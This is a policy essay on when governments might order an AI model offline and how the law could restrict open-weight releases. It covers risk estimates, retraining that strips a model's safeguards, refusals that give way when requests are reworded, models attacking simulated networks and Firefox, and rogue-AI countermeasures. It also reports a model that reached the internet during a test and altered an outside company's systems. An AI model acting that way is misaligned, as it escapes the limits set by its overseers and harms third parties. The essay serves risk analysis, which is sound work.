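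The longer a shutdown lasts, the greater the risk needed to justify it. As a rough example, suppose that keeping a model offline costs the developer and its customers $50 million a day, and that officials see a 2% chance that the model will otherwise cause $5 billion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million, which justifies a shutdown of up to two days. A 19-day shutdown would cost $950 million, so the chance of damage would have to be at least 19%. If attackers could do half of the damage with other models anyway, the required chance would rise to 38%. But if the possible damage were $500 billion and attackers could do none of it with other models, a chance of about 0.2% would justify the 19-day shutdown.

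People who fear a catastrophe and people who expect an ordinary security flaw can therefore draw opposite conclusions about an order from the same evidence. They could still agree on a short initial pause, during which officials and the developer would check how dangerous the model was and whether other models could do the same. In June, Anthropic reviewed the report and compared Fable 5 with other models only after the order took effect.

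### If a shutdown fails

Some researchers have considered what governments could do about an AI system that had spread beyond any company's control. Gruetzemacher (2026) argues that researchers have worked extensively on preventing this but very little on how to respond if it happens. The paper proposes a framework for containing the system, neutralising the threat, and preparing infrastructure and institutions so that society can withstand the damage.

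RAND has studied the most extreme options. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines three that a government could in principle carry out quickly and without other governments' agreement:

- **A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse.** A nuclear explosion high above the Earth produces a burst of energy that can damage electronics and power grids over a wide area. It would also disable hospitals, water systems and communications, and another nuclear power might mistake it for an attack.
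- **A global internet shutdown.** This would stop copies of the AI from communicating or spreading over the internet, but each copy could keep running wherever it had power. The people trying to find the copies would lose the internet as well.
- **Specialised "tool" AI.** Governments could release narrower AI systems to counter the rogue one. This might do less damage than the other two options, but the new systems would have to work inside computers that belong to other people, and governments might lose control of them too.

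All three are so destructive or uncertain that a government would need to be very sure of the threat before using them. In a RAND exercise, *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior US officials advising the president during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They found they first needed to establish who or what was behind it. Hugging Face had the same problem in July, on a much smaller scale, and identified the source only because OpenAI found the evidence in its own systems.

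## What changes when model weights are published

When the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026, it kept the weights on computers it controlled. For the next eleven days, the company could have blocked a user, added a filter or withdrawn the model. On 27 July it published the weights, and anyone could then copy the model.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the documentation released with the weights, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which K3 uses 104 billion for each token. Fortune (2026) called it the largest open-weight language model available. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, K3 stores weights in a four-bit format, so they take up about 1.4 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a user needs at least 18 of them just to hold the model. Three eight-chip servers would be enough and would cost $48 an hour to rent, at $2 per chip. A hobbyist's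 computer cannot run K3, but a small company or a criminal group could afford to rent the servers.

### What the developer loses

Moonshot can no longer recall K3, make users install a fix or suspend someone who runs the model privately. In June, Anthropic added a filter to Claude Fable 5 that covered every user at once, which no developer can do for a published model.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point out that developers of open models cannot by default see how their models are used, whether a user runs them privately or on rented machines. However, some companies specialise in hosting open models and know which model each customer is using. A developer could arrange some monitoring with these companies, although users could avoid it by moving to private hardware. Malicious users can also ignore licence conditions, which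 developers can rarely enforce.

Other people can also retrain a published model to remove its safeguards. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, did this to OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before the company released it. The retrained model refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. A published model's refusals therefore deter casual users but not determined ones. Customers who fine-tune a hosted model can weaken its safeguards too, but the provider still holds the weights and can end those customers' access.

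### What users gain

A hospital that runs an open model can keep patients' records on its own machines, train the model further on those records, and use the same version for years. A provider can change or retire a hosted model at any time. Fable 5, for example, disappeared in June without warning.

Open models are often cheaper as well. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute, compared the cost of one long simulated cyberattack at the developers' advertised prices. The attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the cheaper models did not always get as far. These prices are for the developers' own services, but a customer with only a few requests a day would lose money by renting three servers to run K3.

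When weights are published, safety researchers can study a model without negotiating access. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded GLM-5.2 and tested it on its own servers (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). To measure the full abilities of the leading American models, CAISI needed versions with some safeguards switched off, which the public cannot get. Some research on how models work internally is impossible without the weights. Scientists can also repeat old experiments on an open model, whereas a company may have withdrawn a hosted one.

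Even with the weights, outsiders cannot easily check whether K3 was trained on the questions in a test, because NVIDIA lists its training data as undisclosed. Kapoor and colleagues write that developers of open models also usually miss out on the user feedback that companies collect from hosted services and use to improve those services.

### Comparing a release with what already exists

The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds, which depends on what the model is compared with. A model may add a lot to what people can find on the internet, less to what they can get from a hosted model, and almost nothing to what they can get from an open model released a month earlier.

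Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for assessing it:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how serious the threat already is without open models.
3. Establish how well existing defences deal with it.
4. Look for evidence that open models make it worse than those existing tools and defences would suggest.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk, perhaps with the same models.
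6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

The group applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and judged six of the analyses incomplete. An incomplete analysis does not prove that the danger is small. The group itself judged that open image generators had considerably increased the risk of fake sexual images of real people, and that good defences were hard to find.

Developers cannot decide whether to release a model using the framework alone, because it does not weigh benefits against risks or cover dangers that nobody has thought of. Comparing each release with the previous one also lets risk accumulate. If every developer may exceed the most dangerous existing open model by 10%, seven successive releases can nearly double the danger, even though each passes the test. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend considering absolute risk as well.

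### A cybersecurity example: finding and exploiting flaws

Criminals can break into companies by exploiting flaws in their software. When Kapoor and colleagues considered automated searches for such flaws in early 2024, both attackers and defenders already had "fuzzing" tools, which feed a program unusual inputs until it fails. Defenders also had several layers of security and "bug bounties", which are payments to outsiders who report flaws.

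The group knew of no attackers who had successfully used an open model to automate the search. It also doubted that a closed model's provider would reliably notice such attackers, because security staff make the same requests for legitimate reasons. It rated the marginal risk as low, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improvements in models would not dramatically favour attackers.

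There is now much more evidence for the fourth step. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), testers gave K3 access to a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 completed it in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that Google's Chrome browser uses to run web pages' code. K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the best models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

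K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks if someone gave it initial access. They could not conclude more because the simulated network had no active defenders, did not penalise the model for setting off alarms, and was deliberately built with a route for the attack. They published their first results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights, when the company could still have withheld them.

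Four closed models available to the public had already completed the same attack, so K3 did not introduce a new ability. But the testers had switched off some safeguards on the American models, which ordinary customers cannot do. A criminal whom OpenAI or Anthropic would block therefore gains more from K3 than this comparison suggests. The marginal risk depends partly on how well the safeguards on closed models work.

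Even before anyone retrains an open model, how often it refuses depends on how requests are worded. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of openly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-development tasks that stated no harmful purpose. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that the non-profit SaferAI had found no refusals in its cyber and biology tasks.

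Open models can also weaken an existing defence, the repair of known flaws. *Open-weight models*, a page that collects Epoch AI's research, describes an October 2026 experiment with Firefox, whose developers publish some security fixes in the browser's source code before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 apiece. Each attack required only one click from the victim. A full assessment of marginal risk would also compare this cost with that of using a skilled person or a closed model for the same work. Browser makers can respond by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

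### A biology example: a novice in a laboratory

Someone with almost no laboratory experience who wants to produce a dangerous virus can already find much of the relevant information on the internet, and Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies in which language models did not significantly improve people's access to it. Lack of information may not be the main obstacle, because laboratory work also takes practical skill, equipment and materials, and governments can restrict some of those materials.

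Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the practical part directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, worked alone on laboratory tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have internet access and the leading hosted models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The other 76 had internet access but no AI. The people judging the results did not know which group each participant was in.

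Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, which was close to statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of 22 intermediate stages. The researchers estimated from all the tasks combined that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

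The trial is good evidence against a very large effect from those models, but it was too small to rule out a moderate one. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group to finish the core tasks, but so few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants also received a working laboratory and its materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. But a trained biologist might get more out of the models than a novice.

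None of the models in the trial was open-weight, but like published models, they ran without the filters that companies put around hosted ones. CAISI judged the open-weight model GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which came out after the trial ended. Anyone can therefore now download a model that is probably at least as capable in general as those the novices used, but the trial does not show how much such a model would help a novice.

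### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues studied how much releasing gpt-oss-120b would add to what attackers could already do. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of millions of dollars, and used OpenAI's own training tools to make the model as capable as they could in biology and cyberattacks. They then compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

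In biology, the retrained model scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's tests, where it led by one point. It was generally the best of the open models, though often by a small margin. In tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web access. Retraining barely improved its cyber skills. On simulated networks, neither it nor o3 completed an attack without hints.

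A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal safety group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach this threshold. OpenAI published the weights in August 2025.

The method is more demanding than testing how often a model refuses, because it assumes attackers will remove the refusals. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and most of its tests used harmless questions in place of dangerous work. A better-equipped attacker might have got better results from the model. The comparison with other open models is biased the other way, because Wallace and colleagues did not retrain those models and so probably underestimated their capabilities. The results also became outdated quickly. Within a year, K3 completed a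 simulated network attack without hints, although on a different network.

### Safeguards that survive retraining

If a developer leaves dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data, an attacker has to teach the model that knowledge instead of just removing its refusals. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. A filter flagged documents containing words associated with biological threats, and in some versions a small AI model then checked the flagged documents. The strictest filter removed 8 to 9% of documents, and filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used in training.

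The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated tests but much worse on tests of the sensitive subjects. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Other safeguards usually fail within a few hundred steps.

That is a large improvement, but the attack was still small. It took about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by the formula 6ND, or roughly nine hours on one H100. The attacker that Wallace and colleagues imagined could use far more compute. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. No defence that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood retraining combined with supplied information.

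It is also uncertain how well the method would work on a model like K3, which has 400 times as many parameters. OpenAI halved the amount of some biological material in gpt-oss's training data, and Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect on the model's biology scores. Removing nearly all of it may work better. Filtering has a more basic problem in cybersecurity, because a model that can find and repair flaws in a program already has much of the skill needed to exploit them.

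### How far open models trail closed ones

Most estimates in 2026 put the best open models two to seven months behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each major open model's lag from the date a publicly available closed model first matched its general score. K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot published its weights. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 175.

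| Estimate | What it measures | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | Average of the best since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber ability | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
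| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General ability | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

Epoch AI's October figure is about twice Raschka's, but the two concern different models, because Epoch AI's came out before Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro. They also measure different abilities, and a model can be further behind in one than in another. K3 ranked fourth in the world on a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, but did much worse than the leaders on the government's cyber tests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the weaker cyber results. A model that learns from a rival's answers would learn least about subjects on which the rival refuses to answer. GLM-5.2 showed the opposite pattern, as CAISI matched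 its cyber ability to a closed model released about four months earlier and its overall ability to one released about six months earlier.

The measured lag also depends on which dates are used. K3.1 Pro's lag grew from 64 to 93 days in the 29 days after its weights came out because no better open model replaced it. The model had been available as a hosted service since 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), and counting from that day, the lag was only 52 days. Raschka points out that companies may have had private models with the same scores earlier, in which case the true gap is longer.

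Public tests may overstate the abilities of open models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found that they lag by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, or train it on the questions by accident. Z.AI placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in programming, but on CAISI's unpublished programming test it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

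### What the lag gives defenders

AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders, some of whom may get a new closed model early, as Anthropic's partners did with Claude Mythos 5. Suppose defenders need two months to find the flaws that a new model can exploit, one month to write repairs and two more for most users to install them, or five months in total. A seven-month lag would leave two months to spare, while a three-month lag would give attackers an open model that can exploit those flaws two months before most users have installed the repairs.

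AISI found that open models released in the first nine months of 2025 lagged behind closed models in cyber abilities by six to ten months, and that those it tested in 2026 lagged by four to seven months. Epoch AI's later estimate of six to seven months lies within both ranges, so it is unclear whether the lag is still shrinking. In June 2026, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) agreed with the cybersecurity agencies of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand that nobody could keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious users any longer. K3's results a month later showed that the best closed models still had a substantial lead. Restricting access to those models could therefore still delay malicious users from getting the strongest abilities, but only for as long as that lead lasted.

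Even if open models stay the same number of months behind closed ones, the lag helps defenders less when closed models improve faster, because defenders have more to repair in the same time. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances in cyber ability that AISI had recorded. With a lag of four to seven months, open models would reach the same abilities between August and November, although AISI warned that it could not predict from its measurements whether open models would match such a jump.

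Preparation time also helps less in biology, where defenders may need new vaccines, tests or controls on laboratory supplies. If those take two years, it makes little difference whether open models are three or seven months behind.

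## Legal ways to restrict open-weight models

A government that wants to give defenders more than a few months to prepare can try to delay or prevent the publication of weights. It can also allow publication but restrict who may host a model or use it in a business.

The difference matters most for foreign models. Congress could forbid Amazon to publish a successor to Ergo, but Moonshot is in Beijing and would not have to obey. Congress could still forbid American companies to offer Moonshot's Kimi K3. Hugging Face would then have to take down the files, and cloud companies would have to stop selling access to the model. A ban on business use would also cover companies that run K3 on their own servers. Neither ban would remove copies that people already have. K3's 1.4 terabytes take a little over three hours to download on a one-gigabit connection, and anyone who hadn't downloaded the model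 before a ban could try a site outside the US.

Officials worry that criminals or terrorists will misuse an open model, whoever made it. They also worry that Chinese models contain hidden flaws or will make American companies dependent on Chinese suppliers. Keeping Chinese models out of government offices may help with the second worry but does almost nothing about the first.

| Measure | Who must obey | What it stops | How people can avoid it |
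|---|---|---|---|
| Testing or licensing before release | Developers under the country's jurisdiction | Publication of models that fail | Publish from another country |
| Staged release | The same developers | Publication before the earlier stages end | Leak the weights during an early stage |
| Export control on weights | Anyone who sends controlled weights to a foreign country or person | Transfers of unpublished weights | Publish the weights, under current rules |
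| Entity List | Anyone who supplies American technology to a listed developer | Supplies to the developer | Buy through front companies |
| Supply-chain security rules | Companies in the US | Hosting, sale or business use of the foreign models covered | Retrain and rename the model |
| Procurement ban | Government agencies and their suppliers | Government use, and sometimes use in suppliers' products | Conceal which model a product uses |
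| Liability for hosts | Cloud and hosting companies | Hosting that a company considers too risky | Run the model privately or use a foreign host |
| Official security warning | Nobody | Some business use, by discouraging it | Ignore the warning |

### Testing, licences and staged release

Under a licensing law, a developer would submit a model for testing and wait for permission to publish it. The US has only a voluntary review, which President Trump ordered in June 2026. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), the threat of immediate export controls backs this review. The review apparently excludes open-weight models. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) considers this a mistake. During a cybersecurity test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet and altered an outside company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights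 of a newer version, and MacCarthy sees no reason why publishing the weights should excuse it from the same testing.

Regulators can test an open model with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. They would then refuse a licence only if the retrained model was dangerous. This answers the common objection that testing an open model is pointless because users can remove its safeguards. MacCarthy gives a weaker reply, that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, although a provider can cut off customers who try.

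*Responsibility follows control*, an essay on AI regulation, would allow a government to block a release only if safeguards in products and rules on use could not prevent a serious danger in time. It asks for extraordinary evidence but also accepts that publication is effectively irreversible. These positions are in tension because, for a new ability, the best evidence of harm may come from real attacks, which happen after the weights are published.

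Staged release is a milder measure. A developer might offer a hosted version first, then give the weights to selected researchers, and publish them only if nothing serious goes wrong. If Moonshot had been required to host K3 for 90 days before releasing the weights, instead of eleven, K3's lag behind closed models would have been 174 days instead of 95, giving defenders almost twice as long to prepare.

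However, each early recipient could leak the weights. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone posted the weights online within about a week. Early access to hosted models carries less risk. Two people quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) said the White House has begun to decide which organisations get early access to the leading hosted models, although an official denied that the White House approves releases.

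An American licence or waiting period would not apply to the strongest open models, because they are Chinese, but Beijing could impose its own. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, and some observers took this as a promise that open releases would continue. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi also called for AI to be secure and controllable in the same speech. Webster thinks China has not yet decided how to balance these two goals.

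### Earlier decisions in Washington and Brussels

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, published a report advising against limits on open weights. The NTIA found too little evidence to justify restrictions, but also too little to rule them out for future models. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew.

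Many organisations had sent the agency their views. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024), for example, argued that open models increase competition and that the Constitution limits the government's power to stop people from publishing them.

The NTIA based its advice on 2024 models, so the advice does not settle what to do about K3. The government tests of K3 and the experiments with Firefox are the kind of evidence the agency wanted officials to collect. The agency did not specify how much danger would justify a restriction, and no later administration has either.

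The EU's AI Act exempts open models from some of its requirements. Normally, the provider of a general-purpose model has to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. A provider is exempt from this if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights and information about the model's design and use. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

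The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, and training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so K3 would cross that line if Moonshot trained it on more than about 16 trillion tokens. DeepSeek trained the much smaller model underlying R1 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so K3 is probably above the line. Guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025 also exclude models whose licences forbid commercial use or require companies with very many users to ask for separate permission.

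A large open model therefore has the same testing and reporting duties as a closed one, but the Act does not forbid its publication.

### Why export law leaves published weights alone

The main US export rules do not cover published information, which is information the public can get without restrictions on passing it on. Separate rules for military technology have a similar exclusion. An article in Lawfare about biological information notes that a company's proprietary information and confidential test results generally do not count as published. Officials may therefore be able to control weights while they are on a company's private servers, but not after the company has posted them on Hugging Face.

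The exclusion makes practical sense because a foreign government can read a published file as easily as anyone else. It also protects scientific discussion and avoids a constitutional dispute over whether people need permission to publish.

But the Commerce Department wrote these rules and has narrowed the exclusion before. In the 1990s, the department refused to apply the exclusion to encryption software. Since 2020, the rules have also covered files posted online that a machine can use directly to make a gun. Weights resemble those files because a computer can run them without anyone understanding them, so the department could try to write a similar exception. It would first have to classify the weights, and Mayer Brown (2026) points out that the June letter to Anthropic did not identify any product that the models were needed to develop, produce or use.

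The Biden administration chose not to control open weights when it wrote the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration later withdrew. The rule created a category, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that the rule would have barred exports of these weights to the most restricted group of countries, which included China. Elsewhere, only companies headquartered in the US or a close ally could have stored them, and only in data centres that met strict security standards.

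The controls exempted open weights. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, they also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, even those above the threshold. There was little point in restricting a model when anyone could download a better one. This second exemption would have covered more closed models as open models improved. The best open models now trail the best closed ones by about three months in general ability, so by that measure many closed models would have become exempt about three months after release.

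The rule would also have barred a developer from sending its weights to one Chinese customer while allowing it to publish them for the whole world, including China. BIS does not enforce category 4E091, according to Tech Policy Press.

If the department extended controls to open weights, a developer would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded them. An analysis in Just Security argues that this would destroy the core of open access and weaken American open-source AI, while doing little about misuse inside the US. It recommends judging each model separately. *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power* (Schiffer, 2026) goes further, arguing that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI.

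### Controls on the computing power behind open models

Khawam is less pessimistic, arguing in September 2026 that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models if officials apply them at the right chokepoints. Computing power is the strongest candidate, because developers need it before they have any weights to publish.

A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows the gap for chips rented abroad. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or ultimate parents in China or another embargoed country. Exporters also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

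The rule may affect open models more than any control on weights could. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that to become 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Defenders would then have longer to prepare for each new model. But the forecast is Moonshot's own and assumes a complete cut-off, while front companies may preserve some access. The rule also doesn't affect models Moonshot has already published, which hosts outside China will still be able to run for customers from other countries.

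### Blacklists, bans and warnings aimed at Chinese models

The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI laboratories on the Entity List in 2025, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which retells a report by Axios. The list restricts what companies may supply to a listed developer. Downloading a model supplies nothing to its developer, so a listing does not prohibit it, although the article describes a listing as a way to block American access to the laboratories' technology. Z.AI has been on the list since January 2025, under its earlier name, Zhipu, but it has continued to publish its GLM models, and US government testers downloaded one. A listing can still make American companies nervous about doing business with a developer, and it can cut the developer off from American products that the chip controls do not cover.

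Financial sanctions could go further and forbid Americans to deal with a developer at all. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration could sanction Chinese companies that steal intellectual property through distillation. Most sanctions rest on an emergency-powers law that does not let the president restrict the import of "informational materials". In 2020, two federal courts relied on that exception when they blocked orders against TikTok. No court has decided whether model weights count as informational materials.

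Supply-chain security rules rest on the same law and could face the same challenge. They let the Commerce Department prohibit transactions in information technology from countries it considers adversaries, and in 2024 it used them to ban US sales of antivirus software from Russia's Kaspersky. Department officials later circulated draft rules of this kind for Chinese open models. Such a rule could cover hosting and business use as well as sales, but it would have to define a Chinese model, and some companies build their own models by changing Chinese weights. According to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), the American coding company Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, and Thomson Reuters says it has "substantially retrained" Alibaba's Qwen.

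Section 1651 of the Senate's version of the annual defence bill would ban the Defense Department from buying or using models associated with ten Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). The ban would also cover models "substantially derived" from these by fine-tuning, distillation or merging. A separate House bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would apply to the whole federal government and to software built on a banned model.

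A fine-tuned copy is fairly easy to recognise because most of its weights barely differ from the original's, but an inspector has to see the weights to compare them, and a supplier may sell only a hosted service. A distilled model is harder to trace because its weights can be entirely different. Agencies would depend on suppliers' honesty, and a supplier might not know what its own subcontractors used. Zhou expects that government contractors may reduce their use of Chinese models anyway, to avoid the risk.

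Another proposal would have required companies that host Chinese models to guarantee the models' security and accept liability if someone compromised the systems. There is a good argument for giving hosts some responsibility. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes most export controls, argues that the firms providing access to a model are often best placed to stop abuse. A host can notice an account requesting hundreds of attack programs and close it. But no host can guarantee that a model with 2.8 trillion parameters has no hidden flaw, so full liability would amount to a ban on hosting. Hosts could more easily meet a duty to identify large customers, keep records and respond to reports of misuse. Either rule would encourage some customers to run models privately, where nobody else can see what they do.

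Official warnings impose no such costs. The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered advising businesses about the risks of Chinese models. Companies can't act on a warning that says only that a model is Chinese. A warning about specific flaws could be useful, because a company can test for them or limit what the model may do. For example, the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) cites tests in which Chinese models were much easier to manipulate than American ones, and reports that several write less secure code for some users than for others.

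### What the administration had done by December

Earlier proposals had stalled because some officials feared they would harm innovation. Several of those officials had left by July 2026, when K3 revived the debate. Axios reported that the administration now preferred gradual pressure through procurement policies, the threat of Entity List action and public warnings to an outright ban. One source called this approach "slower and more durable".

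The administration did little of this in public over the next four months. In September three US security agencies accused six Chinese developers of industrial-scale distillation, The Next Web reported, but the government did not blacklist them in response. A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne on 20 November said officials had "stopped short" of restricting or punishing Chinese AI companies. Officials were considering a rule that would make American companies disclose on their websites any use of Chinese models. The rule would apply to Airbnb, which uses Qwen for customer service. A US government website had also used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

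The largest step was therefore the November rule on remote computing, which concerns chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get round the controls on chip sales. It does not mention open weights. The procurement bans were still proposals in October, and the defence bill had not become law by early December.

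Some members of Congress want faster action. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), together with the House select committee on China, compared Chinese open models to Huawei's network equipment. A congressional intelligence committee warned about Huawei in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying its equipment because it was cheap and worked well. Replacing it later cost billions of dollars. The two House committees found that American companies already use Chinese models widely and that much of this use is hard to track.

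The comparison between open-weight models and network equipment holds for price and for the difficulty of tracking. It holds less well for the cost of removal, because a company that replaces a model has to test its products again but doesn't have to dig up cables or climb towers. A downloaded model also needs no further contact with its developer, whereas network equipment relies on the manufacturer for updates.

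### Are model weights speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of a "prior restraint", a rule that makes people get permission before they publish. If weights are speech, requiring a licence to publish them would be a prior restraint.

The best-known precedent is *Bernstein v. United States*. In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote an encryption program and wanted to publish its source code. The government classed the program as a munition and required an export licence, so Bernstein sued. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech, and in 1999 an appeals panel ruled two to one that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The panel objected that officials could delay publication indefinitely and had no clear criteria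 for deciding.

The ruling is well known but carries limited legal weight, because the appeals court withdrew it to rehear the case with more judges, and the government relaxed its encryption rules before they could decide. But another appeals court held in 2000 that source code is protected. In 2001, a third appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did, not what it expressed.

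The *Bernstein* panel relied heavily on the fact that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, whereas nobody reads billions of weights for that purpose. Rozenshtein (2024) concludes in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that weights function mainly as instructions for machines. An opposing essay in Lawfare argues that language models are models of expressive activity and have a strong claim to be "pure speech". If courts agreed, they would apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling reason and use the narrowest workable measure. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a middle position, denying that a model's answers are messages from one human to another but accepting that some laws on weights could be unconstitutional.

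Supporters of strict limits see the difficulty too. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, yet they still classify a restriction on open release as an administrative prior restraint. Scher wants much tighter control and also worked on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections without waiting for the courts to decide. The standard protections come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly, carry the burden of proof and submit to prompt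 review by a judge.

Such a law for weights might list the dangerous abilities that justify refusing permission to publish, and give the regulator 30 days to test for them. After that, the developer could publish unless the regulator persuaded a court to prevent it. These safeguards could keep the law from being struck down if courts decided that weights are speech, and would burden the government little otherwise. The deadline would be the hardest safeguard to meet, because although a cyber test may take days, the trial that measured how much AI helped novices in a laboratory took eight weeks, not counting the analysis.

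In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose its American users, accepting the government's concern that China could collect data on about 170 million Americans. A Chinese model that runs on an American company's servers need not send any data to China, so the government would have to justify a ban on hosting or using it by another danger, such as hidden flaws. A ban on government purchases is legally safer, since the government has wide freedom to choose what it buys.

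### The safe-harbour proposal

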